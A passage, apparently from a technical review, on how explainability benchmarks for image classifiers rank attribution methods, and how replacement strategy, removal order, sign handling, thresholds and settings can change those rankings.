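The claim that such maps are faithful "by definition" also depends on which metric defines faithfulness. The dog example has one best order for insertion and another for deletion, and CoPAIR improved one area but worsened the other. A searched map can be the best answer to a precise question, such as which regions restore the score fastest on a blurred background, without showing that the network relied on those regions in the whole photograph.

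The case against searched maps starts from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. The search tries thousands of masked images and keeps the combinations with the best scores. Those images are unlike the network's training data, so the search may pick combinations that score well only because of quirks in how the network handles unfamiliar images. *Learn to Rank* acknowledges that training on individual pixels could exploit weaknesses of a particular network. To reduce this risk, it ranks regions on a grid that changes between training steps, and it penalises isolated peaks in the map.

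Results on other scores help separate the two explanations only if those scores differ enough from the one the search optimised. AHA does best on ROAD, the removal test that hides the shape of the mask, scoring 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. With Ra-NEM, deleting 17 per cent of an image is enough to change ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24 per cent for RISE and 31 per cent for IG. Both results are evidence against overfitting to the exact score that was optimised. But both tests also remove pixels in order of importance, so a map that exploits the network's response to missing pixels could do well on them too.

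Møller and colleagues also found that Ra-NEM beat RISE and IG whether the replacement was noise, zeros or blur. Ra-NEM was trained with those same three kinds of replacement, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar one.

Testing a map on another network is a better check, because a map that exploits the quirks of one network should not score well on a second. *Learn to Rank* trained AHA for ViT-B/32 and scored its maps on ViT-B/16. Insertion minus deletion was 0.650, only 9 per cent below the 0.715 of a version trained for ViT-B/16. MDA's maps lost 24 per cent in the same test, which suggests that searching each image separately fits the maps more closely to the particular network. Good transfer may mean that a map captures evidence both networks use, but it may also mean that the map shows where the object is and reveals little about how one network recognises it.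 AHA's close match with object outlines has the same two explanations.

Researchers can also check whether a map changes when they scramble the classifier's weights. Ra-NEM passes this test, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the maps before and after. But its masking network takes its input from the classifier's internal layers, so scrambling them would probably change the map even if Ra-NEM had learned only to outline objects. The result is therefore weak evidence unless researchers retrain the masking network after scrambling the weights.

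A planted shortcut is more informative because the researchers know what the map should show. *Learn to Rank* fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 with a white circle in every training picture of sunglasses. The network then correctly classified every sunglasses picture that had the circle. AHA, trained on the original network, at first highlighted ordinary features of the class and missed the circle, as expected, since without refinement it doesn't use the network it explains. Over up to five refinement steps using the fine-tuned network, its maps shifted towards the circle. Optimising the removal curves can therefore reveal something the network uses, though the paper shows this only in example pictures and doesn't report how often it happened.

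FunnyBirds, with its removable bird parts, could provide a larger test of the same kind. Researchers could search for the best ranking using grey or blurred cut-outs, then compare it with the effect of removing whole parts, which the network has learned to handle. A map should keep its lead under part removal only if it has found the evidence the network uses, rather than exploiting the cut-outs. For ordinary photographs, researchers could score the maps found by search with a model not used in the search.

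## How the replacement for removed pixels changes the ranking

Networks respond oddly to regions replaced with grey or blur. A search can exploit these responses, which also affect the scores of ordinary maps. Different replacements lower the class score by different amounts, so the method that ranks first can change with the replacement.

### Grey and black patches carry information

An ordinary network processes a black square as part of the picture, whereas people see it as missing information. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that blacked-out pixels push predictions towards unrelated classes and keep the network from making good use of the visible regions, an effect it calls missingness bias. In one of its examples, reprinted in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), regions are removed from a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 then predicts classes such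 as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", whether the removed regions are the most salient, the least salient or random. A vision transformer, which can skip the removed patches altogether, keeps its original prediction or makes another reasonable one.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that removing random patches of 16 by 16 pixels lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most salient regions first. They explain that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the salient regions form one connected gap. A random attribution map could therefore score better than a good one on a removal curve.

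In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) removed individual pixels from the input to VGG-16, using both zeros and random noise as replacements. At first, the class score fell faster when pixels were removed in random order than in Grad-CAM's order, but this advantage shrank as more pixels were removed. They then took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removed those in random order. The score fell faster than with either Grad-CAM's order or a fully random one, so both the location and the spacing of the removed pixels matter.

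In the ROAR experiments of Song and colleagues, compact gaps lowered accuracy more than scattered ones, probably because ROAR retrains the network on the altered images. A network trained on images with scattered gaps can learn to work around them, but such gaps disrupt a network that was never trained on them. The choice of whether to retrain can therefore favour smooth maps or scattered ones, regardless of which pixels the network uses.

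Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which applies the mask at every layer of the network and fills a thin border around each gap with averages of neighbouring values. With layer masking, a ResNet-50 keeps a top-1 accuracy above 70 per cent when half of an image's patches are removed at random. Evaluator models use training to reduce the bias caused by replacing pixels, but they add a second network.

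### Realistic filling can put the evidence back

A generative model can fill the gap with something that looks natural, but it may also restore what the tester wanted to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if the tester hides a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case, in which a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow. When the tester removes the snow, the generative model paints in more and the class score hardly moves, so the faithful map looks wrong. If a map marks the dog, the generative model may replace the dog with snow too, which adds evidence for the husky class. The test therefore fails when the network relies on the background, which is when a map would be most useful.

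Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement that removes information without producing unfamiliar images. They measured information removal by how far the logits fell, and unfamiliarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also produced less familiar images. Even when the replacement covered the whole picture, the network confidently predicted a class in most cases.

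Their own replacement is an image optimised so that the network's last layer receives only zeros. It achieved a better balance than the others, but it looks different for every network, and the optimisation may not find the best such image.

### In a linear model, the replacement decides the best map

Unfamiliar images are only part of the problem. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, so that no image can confuse the model. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the score by

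$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

In a linear model, replacing a pixel of weight $w$ and value $x$ with $r$ lowers the score by $w(x - r)$, which is also the pixel's integrated gradients (IG) attribution when the baseline is $r$. The best order for a removal curve therefore removes the pixels with the largest drops first, and this order can change with $r$. Suppose one pixel has weight 2 and value 0.6, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Replacing the first with black (0) lowers the score by 1.2, and replacing the second lowers it by 0.9, so the first should be removed first. With mid-grey (0.5), the drops are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second should be removed first.

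Neither order is a mistake. One describes the pixels' importance compared with black and the other their importance compared with grey.

Picard and colleagues prove that when zeros replace the input pixels of a linear model, the best methods are Input×Gradient, IG, leave-one-out and RISE. When the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, they conclude that the input gradient and SmoothGrad are best, because the effect then depends only on the weights. This second conclusion has a sign error. The noise is positive on average, so it raises the score at pixels with positive weights, and the score falls fastest when noise is added first to the pixels with the most negative weights. The best order is therefore the reverse of the gradient's order. The broader result still holds because the two replacements require different rankings.

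In tests on a ResNet-50 with 11 replacements, the deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues explain that insertion starts from such an image and gives the best score to the method that gets the network out of that state in the fewest steps. The stability may therefore reflect a shared bias.

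### IG comes first or last

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, varied the replacement more systematically. They compared five kinds:

- the mean colour of the dataset
- patches from a random training image
- a single colour drawn from the image itself
- classical inpainting from the surrounding pixels
- inpainting by a diffusion model, a generative model that produces realistic images

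They combined these with four patch counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50, which gives 40 set-ups. In separate comparisons, they tried different patch shapes and a vision transformer. They ranked six methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs.

The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most influential patches were removed first and 23 when the least influential were removed first. The following rankings order three of the methods from best to worst in four tests. They use the absolute values of the input gradient.

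| Replacement | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Training-set patches | IG, LRP, input gradient | LRP, input gradient, IG |
| Diffusion filling | LRP, input gradient, IG | IG, LRP, input gradient |

IG ranks first in the top-left and bottom-right tests and last in the other two. Changing either the replacement or the removal order therefore switches its rank, while changing both leaves it the same. LRP beats the input gradient in all four tests, so only IG's position relative to the other two methods changes. Anyone wanting to promote IG could choose one of the two tests it wins and describe that test as standard practice.

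### A reliability score for replacements

To compare the replacements, Blücher and colleagues remove patches in random order and measure the area under the curve of the original class's probability. They call this area R-OMS ("reference out-of-model-scope"). A high value means the network still recognises much of the original image, which they take as a sign of reliable predictions.

Diffusion filling had the highest R-OMS. Filling with patches from training images gave a low R-OMS, even though the patches come from real photographs, because their content contradicts what remains visible of the original image. The spread in R-OMS was 0.188 between replacements, 0.074 between numbers of patches, 0.055 between networks and 0.037 between patch shapes. The choice of replacement therefore affected R-OMS most, and using patches that follow the outlines of whole objects made little difference.

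Simple replacements such as the mean colour were more reliable with a few large patches, while both kinds of inpainting were more reliable with many small ones, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly.

R-OMS also explains the reversals in the table. When the most influential patches are removed first, a map can beat the random order by at most the R-OMS, because the area under the curve can't fall below 0. When the least influential patches are removed first, the limit is 1 minus the R-OMS, because the area can't exceed 1. If the R-OMS is 0.1, for example, the largest possible improvement is 0.1 in the first test and 0.9 in the second.

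The results of Blücher and colleagues match this account. When the most influential patches were removed first, the gaps between the methods' curves widened as R-OMS rose (a correlation of 0.88). When the least influential were removed first, the gaps narrowed (−0.92). The more informative tests in the table should therefore be training-set patches with the least influential removed first, and diffusion filling with the most influential removed first. Both rank LRP first, input gradient second and IG third.

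A high R-OMS doesn't prove that a replacement is reliable, because one that restores the evidence also keeps the class probability high. A tester who replaced each patch with itself would get the highest possible R-OMS but learn nothing about any map.

Blücher and colleagues have some evidence that diffusion filling is better than that. On the vision transformer, it had much the same R-OMS and effect on the network's internal activations as leaving the patches out, which can't restore anything. This is reassuring for typical photographs, but it doesn't rule out individual cases like the husky in the snow.

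### How leaked information pulls the two orders apart

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to reduce the leak that lets a retrained network predict the class from the shape of the gaps left by removed pixels. They attribute conflicting rankings between removal orders to the same leak. It keeps accuracy high, which lowers a map's rank when the most relevant pixels are removed first and raises it when the least relevant are removed first.

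Their CIFAR-10 results follow this pattern. SmoothGrad applied to IG produced the masks that revealed the most about the class. When a constant colour replaced the removed pixels, SmoothGrad ranked last of four IG variants if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and best if the least relevant were removed first. With ROAD's replacement, both removal orders gave the same ranking, which was SmoothGrad, plain IG, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, from best to worst.

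The leak can't be the full explanation, because a network can use it only after learning from masked images. Without retraining, the two orders also gave unrelated rankings when a constant colour replaced the removed pixels (a correlation of 0.01). ROAD's filling raised the correlation to 0.58, nearly as high as with retraining. The more likely cause in the network that was not retrained is missingness bias, which a less conspicuous filling also reduces.

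Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement between the orders may not be desirable, since a method can be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. This is a reason to be cautious about any score that treats disagreement purely as noise.

### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues propose the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which adds a map's improvement over the random order in both tests. Let $A_{\text{most}}$ be the area when the most influential patches go first, $A_{\text{least}}$ the area when the least influential do, and $A_{\text{random}}$ the R-OMS. A good map makes the probability fall early in the first test, so $A_{\text{most}}$ should be low, and keeps it up in the second, so $A_{\text{least}}$ should be high. (One equation in the paper labels these directions the other way round, but its figure and its definition of the gain agree with this reading.)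 The sum is

$$\text{SRG} = (A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{random}}) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

When both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels, removing the least influential patches from a picture gives the same image as inserting only the most influential ones. SRG is therefore the insertion area minus the deletion area, a difference that several of the search studies also use.

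The 40 set-ups gave only seven different rankings on SRG, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0005 on SRG, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 on the one-sided gains. If a replacement lowers the probability by a similar amount whatever order the pixels are removed in, the subtraction removes that effect.

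These are SRG results for one ResNet-50, with 25 patches and classical inpainting as the test's replacement:

| Method | SRG (high is good) |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same inpainting as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff (removes one patch at a time) | 0.33 |
| Input gradient, smoothed | 0.30 |
| Input gradient | 0.25 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.23 |
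| IG, smoothed | 0.12 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.05 |

Shapley values score 0.07 higher on SRG when they use the same replacement as the test. Without that match they still beat LRP by 0.05, and Blücher and colleagues conclude that matching replacements do not dominate the benchmark. But the 0.07 gain from matching is larger than the remaining 0.05 lead. On the one-sided gain that removes the most influential patches first, a mismatch lowers the score by only 0.011, so most of the advantage must come from the other half of SRG, which removes the least influential patches first. With either replacement, Shapley values also use the test's 25 patches as their features, while LRP and IG score individual pixels and then average the scores within each patch.

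### The symmetric score still depends on the replacement

SRG depends on the replacement, although Blücher and colleagues say that it separates the benchmark from that choice. Their reason is that R-OMS cancels out of the formula, but the two areas that remain still depend on the replacement. In the linear example with two pixels, a map that ranks the first pixel first has an SRG of 0.15 (better than random) when the replacement is black and −0.10 (worse than random) when it is grey, even though the model is the same.

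Picard and colleagues tested SRG on a ResNet-50 with 12 attribution methods, 10 replacements and 14,000 maps. They found its rankings as unstable as those of deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because their replacements removed too little information. But the training-set patches in that study made the network's confidence fall steeply, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The two studies also differ in their attribution methods and kinds of replacement, and a ranking of 12 methods has more room to change than a ranking of six. Still, the later test shows that the stability Blücher and colleagues found across 40 set-ups doesn't extend to every reasonable replacement.

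SRG also combines insertion and deletion into one score, although an order can do well on one and badly on the other. In the earlier picture with two dogs and some grass, the order dog, grass, dog was the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. The area was the same on both, so its SRG is zero, which is also the average for a random order. SRG therefore doesn't show that this order is useful to someone looking for a small set of regions that restores the class score.

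The score helps when the two removal orders disagree because the replacement lowers every curve, but the disagreement can also arise because the network has redundant evidence or because black and grey are different points of comparison. In those cases, the score averages over a real difference.

### Comparing a map with a random or reversed one

Subtracting the score of a random map can't settle the dispute either, because for a given image and replacement it shifts every method's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The comparison is more useful for spotting poor set-ups. Blücher and colleagues found that a random order consistently beat established methods when R-OMS was low, which suggests that those set-ups measure little of value. But a random map can beat a smooth one, such as Grad-CAM's, just because the pixels it removes are scattered. An equally smooth random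 map would be a fairer baseline.

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) compares a map with its own ranking in reverse instead of with a random map. Its Quality Gap Estimate is the map's score minus the reversed map's score. On a removal curve, reversing the map swaps the two removal orders, so the estimate is the same as SRG, but it also works with other scores, such as how well a map matches an outline.

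They tested how well the subtraction preserves the original score's order. For two small tabular datasets, with 9 and 10 features, they scored every possible ranking, which meant more than 3.6 million per example for the larger dataset. On that dataset, about 85 per cent of pairs kept their order, and matching this by subtracting the average of random rankings took more than six of them. On ImageNet photographs, the reversed map also did better than a single random one, raising the rank correlation with the original score by 0.11 to 0.15 for large patches but only by 0.02 to 0.04 for single pixels.

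This shows that a reversed map is a more efficient reference than a random one drawn again for each map. A benchmark that uses the same random score for every map of an image already avoids the noise from redrawing. The experiments also compare scores under one replacement at a time, so they can't show whether the reversed map makes results agree across replacements.

### Choosing settings to make a method win

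The flexibility matters because researchers usually report only one set-up. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat the choice as an attack on the evaluation. They take settings that are common in the literature and search for the combination that most favours a chosen method. On MNIST, changing only the replacement is enough to change the winner (low is good):

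| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Input gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Neither choice would look suspicious in a paper. Hesse and colleagues also used blur for their keep and remove scores on photographs.

The full search covered 18 combinations of three replacements (blur and two kinds of noise), three settings for the number of pixels removed per step, and whether to normalise the maps. On a set of chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under some combination. Two of those wins were narrow. In one, the input gradient beat KernelSHAP with a score of 19.61 against 19.99. On ImageNet, the input gradient stayed first even when the combination was chosen to favour another method.

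As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks, which they call Mean Resilience Rank. On a scale where 0 is best, the averages over four datasets were 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for the input gradient. The spreads were between 0.14 and 0.31, so the first two are practically tied. On ImageNet, the input gradient had the worst average rank, although it ranked first under the standard settings and all three manipulated ones. The researchers don't explain this conflict.

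Averaging makes it harder to pick one convenient set-up, but someone still has to choose which set-ups to average. Two of the three replacements here are noise, so noise gets two thirds of the weight, and adding another kind of blur could change the result. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. An average rank also hides the reason for a disagreement. A method that is excellent with blur and poor with noise can get the same average as one that is mediocre with both.

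Researchers can also choose the settings before they see the results. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for the image network VMamba, uses a score that combines both removal orders. It fixes the method's settings on separate images and names the mean colour in advance as the main replacement. It then repeats the test on 1,000 held-out images, using blur instead and leaving the maps unchanged. Naming the main replacement in advance prevents researchers from searching for the one that gives the best score, and the blur test can reveal a result that holds only for the mean colour.

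## How signs, thresholds and settings change the ranking

Researchers also make choices about the map before they score it. Most gradient-based methods return three numbers for each pixel, one per colour channel, so researchers have to merge them. They may then drop the signs, add up the values in each patch and cut the map at a threshold. Each step can change the ranking of the pixels or patches, even when the network, the picture and the method stay the same.

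### Merging the colour channels

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) lists four ways to merge attributions across channels: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value, and the square root of the mean square. It warns that the last two discard the sign. Suppose one pixel has attributions of +5, −4 and 0 in its three channels, and another has +1, +1 and +1. The mean ranks the second pixel higher (1 against 0.33), while the other three rules rank the first higher.

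Summing the colour channels makes sense for IG because each value is an amount of change in the score. The sum is the pixel's whole contribution, and the map still adds up to the total change. Taking the mean instead ranks the pixels in the same order. Gradients are rates, so their sum measures only the effect of raising all three channels equally. That sum could be near zero for a pixel whose colour affects the score but whose brightness doesn't.

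Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on how to merge a pixel's colour-channel scores into one, so they tried ten rules and used the best one for each method. Their network answers questions, such as what a small cyan sphere is made of, about computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. They scored maps by mass accuracy, the share of attribution that falls on the object in question, and by rank accuracy, which takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains and measures the share that fall on it.

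Summing squared channel values worked best for mass accuracy, in some cases after dropping negative values, and taking the largest absolute value worked best for rank accuracy. Squaring can raise mass accuracy without improving the pixel ranking. If an object pixel has a value of 3 and three background pixels have 1 each, the object's share is 0.5 before squaring and 0.75 after. Because the rule was chosen separately for each score, the two scores also describe different maps. The IG map left out negative values for mass accuracy but included their size for rank accuracy.

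### Adding up patches

The same problem arises when a tester adds up the pixels in a patch. Here are two patches of four pixels each:

| Value given to the patch | Patch A (6, −5, 4, −4) | Patch B (2, 2, 1, 0) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of signed values | 1 | 5 | B |
| Sum of absolute values | 19 | 5 | A |
| Sum of positive values only | 10 | 5 | A |

If these values are true contributions and the network adds them up, hiding patch A lowers the score by 1 and hiding patch B lowers it by 5. The signed sum therefore ranks the patches correctly for a test that removes whole patches. This may partly explain why dropping signs halved IG's score on IDSDS, the single-deletion test. If the signs don't show support for the class, as with a plain gradient, positive and negative values still cancel in the sum, but the cancellation is meaningless.

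Sarpong and Commey describe a common test called comprehensiveness, which removes the features with the largest absolute attributions and measures how far the prediction falls. As with Keep Absolute, a map can score lower for correctly marking strong evidence against the class.

### Reveal-IG: the same maps scored with and without signs

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, scored eight methods in both ways. Their own method, Reveal-IG, changes what moves along the path. IG moves a single image from the baseline to the picture, whereas Reveal-IG moves a probability distribution over images. It starts with random noise around an average colour, then shifts each pixel's mean $\mu_i$ towards its value in the picture while reducing the noise $\sigma_i$. If $G$ is the average score over images drawn from the distribution, the attribution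 has one part for the moving mean and one for the shrinking noise, each added up along the path:

$$\phi_i = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\,d\mu_i + \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i}\,d\sigma_i$$

The attributions add up to the change in this average score, not to the exact score for the picture. Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per image on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.165 seconds for IG.

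The comparison includes Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), which gives more weight to the parts of IG's path where the logit changes quickly. Murphy and Shrestha tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs, summed the channels for every method, and used blur as the replacement. The table gives insertion area minus deletion area, where higher is better, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. "Magnitude" sorts pixels by absolute value, and "positive" sets negative values to zero before sorting.

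| Method | ResNet-50, magnitude | ResNet-50, positive | ViT-B/16, magnitude | ViT-B/16, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.199 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.004 | 0.366 ± 0.013 | 0.269 ± 0.010 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 ± 0.008 | 0.234 ± 0.009 | 0.377 ± 0.014 | 0.495 ± 0.015 |
| IDG | 0.177 ± 0.008 | 0.100 ± 0.006 | 0.280 ± 0.013 | 0.260 ± 0.012 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 ± 0.008 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.326 ± 0.014 | 0.053 ± 0.009 |
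| Guided IG | 0.133 ± 0.007 | 0.104 ± 0.005 | 0.225 ± 0.013 | 0.243 ± 0.011 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 ± 0.006 | 0.086 ± 0.005 | 0.149 ± 0.011 | 0.198 ± 0.009 |
| IG | 0.080 ± 0.006 | 0.076 ± 0.005 | 0.164 ± 0.012 | 0.209 ± 0.011 |
| Input gradient | 0.021 ± 0.006 | 0.004 ± 0.004 | 0.073 ± 0.012 | 0.021 ± 0.007 |

SmoothGrad changes rank most consistently. On both networks, it scores about twice as high as plain IG when judged by magnitude, but far below IG when judged by positive evidence. The intervals don't overlap in any of these four comparisons. The likely reason for the change, as with the similar swap on AlexNet, is that a gradient's sign doesn't show support for the class.

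On ResNet-50, Blur IG ranks first on magnitude but fifth on positive evidence. Its lead over Reveal-IG on magnitude is within the intervals, but it clearly beats IDG and Guided IG on magnitude and clearly loses to both on positive evidence. On ViT-B/16 it ranks second under both rules, so the method alone can't explain its drop on ResNet-50.

Reveal-IG leads by a large margin on positive evidence for both networks. It also does best on sensitivity-n, which adds up signed values, but with a correlation of only 0.08. Its signs may be better than its rivals', but its map still predicts very little about the effect of removing random sets of pixels.

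### Cutting the map at a threshold

Some tests need a yes or no for each pixel. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise melanoma and compared seven methods on 500 skin images. Each map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, becomes a region by keeping only pixels above a threshold. The score is the region's intersection over union (IoU) with an outline of the lesion, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, but it shows clearly what a threshold does:

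| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| IG | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

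LIME moves from fourth place to second and then first as the threshold rises, because the other methods' regions shrink while its score stays the same.

Aksoy writes that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by "over 200 percentage points". That figure does not measure a change in rank. It compares a method's AUC-IoU, the area under its curve of IoU against threshold, with the same method's IoU at one threshold:

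$$\frac{\text{AUC-IoU} - \text{IoU}(\tau)}{\text{IoU}(\tau)}$$

For IG, this ratio is −32.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.3 and +202.7 per cent at 0.7, a swing of 235.6 percentage points. Most of the swing comes from dividing by a very small IoU, 0.020. IG has the largest swing of any method but ranks last at all three thresholds.

AUC-IoU avoids picking one threshold by using 19 of them, from 0.05 to 0.95. Because that range is 0.9 wide, a method with the same IoU at every threshold gets 0.9 times that IoU. This accounts for LIME's constant difference of −10 per cent. The LIME maps contained only two values before the test began, which is a more likely explanation for LIME's stability than the one Aksoy gives, that LIME uses regions. XRAI also uses regions, and its score changes.

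The area still depends on the size of the values. If an object covers three pixels with values of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the background is 0, the area is about 0.73. Squaring the values doesn't change their order, but it lowers the area to 0.60. Rank accuracy, as Arras and colleagues define it, is 1 in both cases because it uses only the order.

Another option is to keep a fixed number of features instead of those above a fixed value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies this top-k rule when a score requires a selection of features but the method produces a map. This removes the effect of scaling, but someone still has to choose k.

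### Choosing a method's settings by its score

Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In Arras and colleagues' experiments, IG had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with an average-colour baseline and 0.27 with a black one. The average-colour baseline put IG third, behind two versions of LRP. The black one would have put it below Input×Gradient, which scored 0.43. The pictures have grey backgrounds, so a grey baseline removes most of the background from the IG map whatever the network has learned. Part of the gain may therefore come from the match between baseline and background rather than from the network.

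SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 5 per cent. With the settings its inventors recommend, its mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower, barely above the input gradient's. Arras and colleagues could find the best settings because they had outlines of the right objects, which a user with an ordinary photograph doesn't have. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) add in *SAM* that averaging scores over a dataset can hide sensitivity to settings. For some methods, changing only the random seed produced a different map.

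Murphy and Shrestha report Reveal-IG's scores on ResNet-50 with several amounts of noise left at the end of the path. They chose 0.25, which gave the best results on most scores. With almost no final noise (1/256), its magnitude score falls from 0.196 to 0.104, which would move it from second to fifth. Its positive score falls from 0.234 to 0.124 but is still the highest, so its lead on positive evidence doesn't depend on this choice. They also lowered Blur IG's maximum blur from the default of 50 to 10 because it scored better. The test's replacement also uses a blur of 10, so this setting may suit the test more than the network. They left the other competing methods at their default settings.

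*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tries 2,021 combinations of settings on 50 photographs and selects two per method, the best for localisation (how well the map matches the object's outline) and the best for faithfulness (measured by removal curves). It then scores both on 565 other photographs.

For SmoothGrad and IG, the choice of goal hardly mattered. On ViT-B/16 and VGG-16, the same settings won for both goals. The share of attribution inside the object was 0.517 for SmoothGrad and 0.458 for IG on ViT-B/16, and 0.533 and 0.550 on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 the winning settings differed, with these results and 95 per cent intervals:

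| Method and goal | Setting | Share inside object (high is good) | Average logit, first 20% of removal (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, localisation | Noise 0.15 | 0.549 [0.530, 0.569] | 5.17 [5.02, 5.31] |
| SmoothGrad, faithfulness | Noise 0.10 | 0.544 [0.525, 0.564] | 5.19 [5.04, 5.34] |
| IG, localisation | 100 steps | 0.510 [0.488, 0.532] | 5.83 [5.69, 5.96] |
| IG, faithfulness | 50 steps | 0.507 [0.484, 0.529] | 5.82 [5.68, 5.95] |

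The differences between the two settings are much smaller than the intervals. For SmoothGrad, the setting chosen for localisation even does slightly better on the removal curve than the one chosen for faithfulness, which suggests that 50 photographs were too few to tell the two settings apart.

The search covered few settings for either method, so this result doesn't show that the two are insensitive to their settings. The search included three noise levels for SmoothGrad and four step counts for IG. The step counts affect only how precisely the software computes the integral, and IG's baseline was black throughout.

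The paper's own method, the Routing Game, had 672 combinations of settings on ViT-B/16. It treats the backward pass as a game between two players, and its settings include a temperature that controls how strongly attribution concentrates on a few paths. With settings chosen for localisation, the share of attribution inside the object was 0.711 [0.692, 0.730], the best of any method. With settings chosen for faithfulness, that share fell to 0.549 [0.531, 0.567], while the average logit improved from 7.48 to 6.78. A variant of LRP had shares of 0.644 and 0.614 under the same two goals, so the Routing Game scored higher than LRP on this measure when settings were chosen for localisation and lower when they were chosen for faithfulness.

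### Which choices belong to the method?

A choice belongs to the method if it determines the map a user would see without running a test. Examples are the baseline, the noise level, the rule for merging channels and the meaning of a negative value. Choices that the tester can apply to any map belong to the test, such as the patch grid, the threshold, and whether to look for evidence in favour of the class or influence in either direction.

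When researchers use a score to choose each method's merging rule or baseline, as Arras and colleagues do, they rank combinations of method and settings, each at its best on that score. The ranking doesn't show how the methods compare as people would use them, or how the score behaves on a fixed set of maps. Murphy and Shrestha's two columns are easier to interpret because they differ only in how the test handles signs. SmoothGrad's maps are the same in both, so its fall comes from that difference.

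Applying one rule to every method can also favor some methods over others. *Playing the Network Backward* takes the absolute values of all maps before scoring them. This does little harm to an input-gradient map, but it removes IG's distinction between evidence for and against the class. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by counting signed and unsigned maps as separate methods.

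## Whether rankings hold across scores, networks and datasets

Even with every setting fixed, a ranking of methods might change with a different score, network or dataset. Several large comparisons have tested this, mostly by calculating rank correlations.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Suppose one score ranks five methods in the order A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks. For $m$ methods without ties, it is

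$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Four methods move by one place, so $\sum d^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 0.8$. Kendall's τ is based on pairs of methods. Eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two swap, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A τ of 0.6 in one study can therefore mean the same agreement as a ρ of 0.8 in another. Despite the high correlation, a different method ranks first under each score.

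If A instead drops from first to last and the other four methods keep their order, ρ is 0. A single method can therefore cause a low correlation even when the two scores rank all the others in the same order.

These studies rank few methods, so their rankings can also correlate by chance. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of $m$ methods has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, which is 0.38 for eight methods.

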